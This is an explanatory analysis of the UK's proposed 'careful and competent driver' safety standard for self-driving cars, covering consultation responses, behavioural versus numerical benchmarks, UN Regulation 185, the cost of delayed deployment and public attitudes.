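In an invented example, average drivers have 1,000 crashes over a certain distance, careful drivers have 500, and an automated fleet has 450. The fleet caused 30 of its crashes by driving into closed lanes that any careful person would have noticed. It is safer than the average driver, but those 30 crashes break the no-fault standard. It also has fewer crashes than careful drivers, but no careful driver would have entered the closed lanes, so whether it matches a careful driver depends on whether one measures total crashes or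 individual decisions.

Everyone who answered the commissions agreed that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The commissions therefore left the choice to the minister in their joint report of January 2022. The last government proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard and asked for views, which the Department for Transport summarised in *Self-driving vehicles* (2024). Of those who responded, 56% supported the standard and 39% opposed it. Several critics wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that the cars could drive as well as a careful person.

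### "Equivalent to" instead of "higher than"

The Act would allow a higher standard, but the draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers and calls this a minimum. The department argues that nobody has defined anything higher. When it asked what better-than-careful driving would look like, many answers, such as obeying traffic rules, also described careful driving. A higher British standard would add to what the UN's draft rules require of developers. The department expects this would slow authorisation and delay the safety benefits.

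The missing definition is a weak reason against a higher standard, because "careful and competent" has no precise definition either. Some answers to the department's 2025 call for evidence mentioned 1.6 seconds as the response time that courts accept as reasonable. The simulated driver in UN Regulation 157 starts braking after 1.15 seconds. At 30 mph, a car travels 6 metres further in the longer time. A regulator could define a higher standard just by choosing a driver who reacts faster.

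The department also cites Waymo's crash record as a sign of what the technology can do, though it accepts that the record covers only one company. The comparison is with average drivers, so it can't show that the cars match careful ones.

Groups with different interests agree that the standard is demanding. The road-safety body PACTS (2024) called the wording in the Act "a high bar", and techUK, which represents technology companies, considers the standard well above that of the average driver.

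### Behaviour instead of a number

Some people wanted a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport rejected this mainly for lack of data. Suppose careful drivers have two crashes per million miles. In 50 million miles they would have about 100 crashes, and chance would typically move that number up or down by about 10. A fleet with 20% fewer crashes would have to drive roughly that far before the difference could be clearly distinguished from chance. Waymo took four years to drive that far without human drivers, and nobody yet runs self-driving cars at scale in Britain.

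The benchmark would also be difficult to set because crash rates differ between types of road, and problems at some police forces have made local collision figures unreliable. Crash statistics arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to let a car onto the road.

The draft therefore describes how a careful driver behaves. Driving examiners already judge people this way, and two British agencies have adapted the examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method for lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner, a much stricter standard than having passed the driving test.

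Assessing behaviour has an advantage over simulations that start at the moment of danger, because it can cover how the car drove beforehand. Under Principle 3, cars should predict hazards and act in good time. An assessor could therefore fault a car for passing a school too fast at drop-off time, even if it then braked faster than any human could.

However, passing a behavioural test shows that a car can do something, but not how often it fails. Tesla's cars passed 92.9% of their stop-sign tests in Europe, and the draft contains no pass rate to judge that figure against. If a policy passes with a bad habit, every car in the fleet running it has that habit, whereas a human's bad habit affects only the car they drive. Some respondents to the call for evidence warned that automated cars could be consistently wrong in certain situations, according to its summary, also titled *Automated vehicles*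 (2026).

The department expects roads to become safer overall if each car behaves like a careful driver, but that also depends on how many miles the cars drive. If careful drivers crash half as often per mile as average ones, a robotaxi service that replaces 100 miles of ordinary driving with more than 200 of its own would add crashes. Robotaxis drive extra miles when they travel empty between passengers, and they may attract people who would otherwise have taken the bus. The Act does require the minister to check the results in a yearly public report on how the cars perform.

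### Obeying the law and being understood

The draft does not rank its ten principles. Under principle 1, self-driving cars should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, including speed limits. Under principle 5, they should behave in a way that other road users can predict and understand, and signal their intentions clearly.

These aims conflict less often than the American cases suggest. Waymo's cars in San Francisco break a traffic rule when they cross a double yellow line to pass a parked truck. In Britain, the Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear, so a car can obey the law and do what people expect.

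Speeding is also an easier case than it looks. A car doing 30 mph where most people do 36 may annoy the driver behind, but its behaviour isn't hard to understand. Principle 5 does not require a car to copy others. Matching the speed of faster traffic, as Tesla wants its system to do in Europe, would break principle 1.

The standard is harder to apply at amber lights. In Britain a driver must stop at amber unless the car has crossed the line or is so close that stopping might cause a collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph, 25 metres from the line, when the light changes. A person who takes a second to react has less than 12 metres left and would have to brake at nearly 8 m/s², so most people would carry on. An automated car that reacts in 0.2 seconds can stop by braking at about 4 m/s², which removes the justification for driving through. But the driver behind may expect it to go.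 If that driver is following one second behind and takes 1.5 seconds to respond, he or she must brake at nearly 6 m/s² to avoid hitting the automated car.

The exception for collisions could cover this case if the car's software also accounts for the risk of being hit from behind. A policy that checks only whether the car can stop would obey the signal and surprise the driver behind.

techUK wants the minister to apply the principles flexibly, judging whole classes of behaviour in context. This fits the Act, which asks for an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law and not for perfection. The drawback is that developers would learn only case by case which humanlike breaches the minister will tolerate. Tesla's rolling stop, which worked only at nearly empty junctions, would have been an obvious candidate for leniency.

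### Which human drivers count

Under Principle 10, companies and officials should judge whether a car is safe using data on human drivers from comparable places and circumstances. The data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. The published comparisons for Waymo meet neither requirement, because they cover American drivers of every kind.

Drivers who always follow the rules are hard to find, and a developer who instead kept only the trips without a violation would distort the sample. Suppose a sober, attentive driver commits a minor violation about once every 10 miles, at random. About 61% of their 5-mile trips would be free of violations, but only about 5% of their 30-mile trips. The trips kept would be mostly short, and probably on easier roads, so they would no longer represent comparable circumstances.

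The people relevant to principle 10 also differ from those relevant to principle 5. Cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers learn what to expect from everyone on the road, including people who speed. A developer therefore needs recordings of ordinary traffic to predict what others will do and how they will interpret its car, and a more selective sample to judge whether the car drives safely. Principle 10 allows both, since it covers comparisons and evidence about safety, not every use of human data.

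Two further principles concern who bears the risk. Under principle 6, cars should make the roads safer for everyone and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group. A fleet that saved many drivers but endangered cyclists could therefore fail even if total deaths fell. Under principle 7, cars should be considerate around vulnerable people such as pedestrians, cyclists and children. The lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne object in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that "considerate" sounds weaker than the careful and competent standard.

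### The UN regulation

The UN's draft regulation on automated driving systems uses almost the same test, requiring an automated car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The UN's forum on vehicle standards approved the rules on 24 June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they were expected to take effect in about a month.

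The treaty procedure is slower. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still described Regulation 185 as a draft. It will count as adopted and take effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months (by the end of January 2027). *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) explains that in Britain the regulation would inform the technical approval of vehicles, while the 2024 Act adds its own authorisation, licensing and supervision.

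According to the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group, the regulation relies less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence (session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

Britain proposed guidance in May 2026 on how manufacturers should apply the phrase "competent and careful". Under the proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), each manufacturer would explain its approach and could use either a reference driver model or an assessment of behaviour. One company could compare its car with a simulated driver while another relied on something like a driving test. Both methods might be sound, but an approval authority would struggle to tell which car was safer.

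The regulation also prohibits unreasonable disruption to traffic. A second British proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), clarifies that a car may still join from a slip road or wait to turn across traffic, even if others must adjust their speed. The rule against disruption gives regulators grounds to act against needless stops that don't lead to a crash.

### The cost of waiting for better cars

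The main argument against a high bar is that delaying the cars until they meet it would lead to avoidable deaths. *The Enemy of Good*, a RAND study by Kalra and Groves (2017), compared allowing cars onto American roads once they were 10% safer than average drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. It modelled hundreds of combinations of assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of them in the short term and in all of them in the long term, and in some the difference was over half a million lives.

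For example, suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths a year on the trips that automated cars could take over. Automated cars released now would prevent 20 deaths a year for five years, then improve and prevent 60 a year. If they were held back for five years, they would prevent none until their release, then 60 a year. Early release would save 100 more lives in the first five years, and waiting would never make up the difference because both approaches prevent the same number of deaths after that.

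The example assumes that the public and regulators tolerate the early crashes. If a scandal took the cars off the road for more than 20 months after they had improved, the lost benefit would exceed the 100 lives gained. California's freeway ban on Waymo shows that regulators withdraw permission. The example also assumes that cars improve just as much without pressure from a strict standard, though early release could speed improvement by giving developers more experience.

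The Department for Transport argues against a standard above the careful driver because of the harm from delay, but the same argument counts against the standard it chose. If careful drivers crash half as often as average ones, a car that is 20% safer than average would fail the British test, even though it would save lives and, by RAND's reasoning, the minister should allow it on the road.

Fairness is one reason to refuse. A careful person would be less safe in that car than driving their own. Someone hit because of an error that any careful driver would have avoided has a reasonable complaint, even if total deaths fall. Whether fairness outweighs the lives lost by waiting is a moral question that RAND's model doesn't cover.

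### Why people ask more of machines

Many people want self-driving cars to be far safer than the average driver before they will ride in them. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) traced this demand to two biases in three studies with 4,566 people. People distrust algorithms even when the algorithms perform well, and most people believe they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver doesn't seem safer than they are. Both biases proved hard to overcome.

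The second belief is partly reasonable, though. Impaired and distracted drivers raise the average crash rate so much that a sober, attentive person can be right to think they are safer than average. Such a person gains nothing from a car that is only slightly safer than average, and has good reason to ask for the careful driver's standard.

Newer British research suggests that many people find this standard acceptable once they understand it. Participants in six workshops, held for the department in three places, gave it moderate support. They accepted it more readily when they learned that it requires better driving than the average driver's, though they often found the phrase ambiguous. A survey by the research group DG Cities found that setting a standard above the careful driver's could significantly increase public support, even though safety was not a priority for many respondents.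 Neither result shows how people would react after a serious crash.

### How high the bar should be

The Department for Transport's summary of 80 responses reports two main complaints about the British standard. One is that the standard suggests the government accepts the current number of road deaths. This is mostly mistaken, because many of those deaths involve drivers who were not careful, and the number would fall if every driver met the standard.

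The complaint that machines can do better is stronger. An automated car doesn't get distracted and can react faster than any person. If it only has to equal a careful driver, its developer can use the faster reactions to gain speed instead of safety. Speed limits and the safe margins in principle 4 restrict this, but below the limit the developer still has to choose between saving time and preventing injuries.

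Opponents of a higher standard cite longer checks and higher costs, which might keep smaller companies out of the market. One respondent feared that it would make cars too cautious, and another feared that human drivers would respond by driving more aggressively.

The risk that a stricter standard will make cars drive timidly depends more on how the regulator tightens it than on how strict it is. A rule that counted every collision, whoever caused it, would reward a car for creeping along or refusing to merge, but a rule that required the car to detect pedestrians earlier would not. Other drivers also rear-ended Waymo's earlier, more passive cars at a low rate, which gives little support to the fear of timid driving.

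A standard that rises over time might satisfy both sides. Several respondents wanted regular reviews, and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) has asked for them in the EU's rules. The British draft sets no date for a review. The minister's yearly reports could provide the evidence for one if they included mileage as well as crashes. They would also have to include a crash rate for careful drivers, which nobody can yet calculate.
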